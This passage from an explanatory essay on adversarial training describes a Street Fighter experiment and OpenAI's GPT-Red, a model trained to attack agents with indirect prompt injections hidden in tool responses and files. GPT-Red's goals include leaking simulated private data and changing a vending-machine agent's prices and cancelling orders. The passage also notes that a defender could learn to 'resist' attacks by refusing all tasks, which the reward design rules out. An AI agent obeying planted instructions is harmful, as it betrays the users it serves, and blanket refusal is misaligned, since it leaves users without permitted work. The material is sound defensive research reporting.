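| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

A perfect player would hold any attacker to a 50% win rate. League training and PSRO lowered the attacker's win rate from 99% by only a few points, which Li and colleagues count as a gain in robustness. Independent learning lowered it by about as much. With three repetitions and a typical spread of three to five points, the methods that trained two sides can hardly be told apart.

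The ratings show much larger differences. By the usual Elo formula, the league's left-hand fighter should beat the right-hand fighter from independent learning about 95% of the time. Yet an attacker trained specifically to beat that league fighter won 94% of their games. League training used about 14 times as many steps as independent learning, and its gains were mostly against familiar opponents. People could also beat the trained fighters fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moments.

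The experiment covers only one character in one game, and larger populations or longer training might do better. But it does show that a policy trained with a population still needs to be tested against a new attacker.

### GPT-Red and the agents it attacks

Since then, OpenAI has run the loop on a far larger scale. A language-model agent reads web pages, emails and files while it works for a user. Anyone who can write to these sources can plant instructions in them, hoping the agent will follow them. This is an indirect prompt injection. In a direct one, the user tries to override the instructions of the company that runs the agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the company was already using attackers trained by reinforcement learning to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent.

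*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, a language model of the same name that started as a copy of GPT-5.5. It was then trained as an attacker, with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. For each attack, the researchers tell GPT-Red what task another model, the defender, is working on and give it a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. GPT-Red may alter either one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unprotected files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content. It can also test drafts on the defender a limited number of times and observe the reactions, sometimes including the probability the defender gave to each token.

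Automatic checks reject attacks that break these limits. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. Without the task requirement, the defender could learn to resist attacks by refusing to do anything.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders of different strengths. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests the attacker was learning to look for each model's weaknesses. When they replayed later versions of an attacker against earlier defenders, the later versions did better against nearly all of them, so there was little sign of the cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors.

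To compare GPT-Red with human attackers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a public competition in which people had attacked GPT-5.1. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which included changing a price and cancelling another customer's order.

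OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues tested the result in several ways:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| Attacks, datasets and a whole domain (agentic coding) kept out of training | from just over 50% to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking anew in the competition's scenarios | more than 96% |
| People's attacks from the competition | 100% |

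The first row is lower partly because the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Errors in the automatic grading also keep some scores below 100%. But the row is the best evidence in the table of how far the training generalises, and it is consistent with many attacks succeeding when they are of kinds the model has not practised on.

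Fixed collections of known attacks could not have revealed this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's safety report, reports a score of 100% on one such collection for GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the update's two models. The older GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8%, although GPT-Red could find working attacks against all of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 models.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% of queries in the previous generation to 99.79%, and that resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. If every query were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, an attacker using indirect attacks would have needed about 18 attempts for an even chance of succeeding before, and would now need about 330. In practice, the failures may cluster in a few situations, and an attacker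 who finds one of them would need far fewer attempts.

### The limits of the adversary's access

These percentages measure resistance to one adversary with particular powers. GPT-Red could alter one tool response or a few files. Someone who controls several of the websites an agent visits could spread an attack over all of them, which GPT-Red could not do. As with the forklift that the modeller left out of the delivery game, no amount of training will teach an adversary to use a move it lacks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks over several turns, and call robustness "far from solved".

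A policy's failure rate can also depend on how an attack reaches it, which a single figure for "prompt injection" would hide. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

GPT-Red, which had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, succeeded in less than 4% of its attacks on GPT-5.6. It could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 during the test, which is much harder to withstand than a replay of old attacks. But Li and colleagues went further in Street Fighter by training the attacker entirely against the frozen fighter. GPT-Red would probably succeed more often if it trained further against GPT-5.6. KataGo's defenders kept losing to newly trained attackers, which suggests that the difference could be large.

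OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden help from a model, against attackers it had kept out of training. These attackers were quite different from the training attackers and could change their approach over several turns, but Astra still did better than earlier models. This is good evidence that its resistance generalises to some unfamiliar attackers. However, OpenAI built both sets of attackers, so an outsider's attacker might differ more from those used in training.

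### Deciding when to stop

An engineer can run many independent episodes to bound how often a finished policy fails against the latest adversary, but those episodes do not bound how much more harm a best response would do. An adversary that stops finding failures may be too weak, and the engineer cannot find this out by running more rounds of the same training.

In a game as small as the delivery game, the loop has a definite stopping point because a program can compute the best response exactly. But an engineer can also solve a game that small outright, without training an adversary. For a language model, nobody knows how to bound the extra harm, so no number of training rounds is enough to certify the policy.

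There is still a strong case for continuing. Each successful attack is a real failure, at least in the simulated task, and the next round of training can often remove it. According to OpenAI, an early version of GPT-Red found a class of attacks that succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, but these attacks now succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. People could not write enough attacks for such training. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 lost none of its general abilities, unlike the ships that reached their goals less often. Outsiders will also keep looking for attacks even if the developer stops.

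How much each round improves protection depends on the resources of those outsiders. Few of them could match the computation behind GPT-Red. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender missed, and in Go a fresh attacker needed only a small fraction of the defender's training computation. A developer could reasonably stop when finding another attack costs more than an attacker would gain from it. That rule relies on an estimate of attackers' resources and motives, which can be wrong, so it suits a vending machine better than an agent with access to a company's bank account. For an agent with that access, the developer can also limit the damage of a successful attack, for example by having a separate program block any payment that a person has not approved. This works however the attacker words the instructions, provided that the agent has no other way to make a payment.
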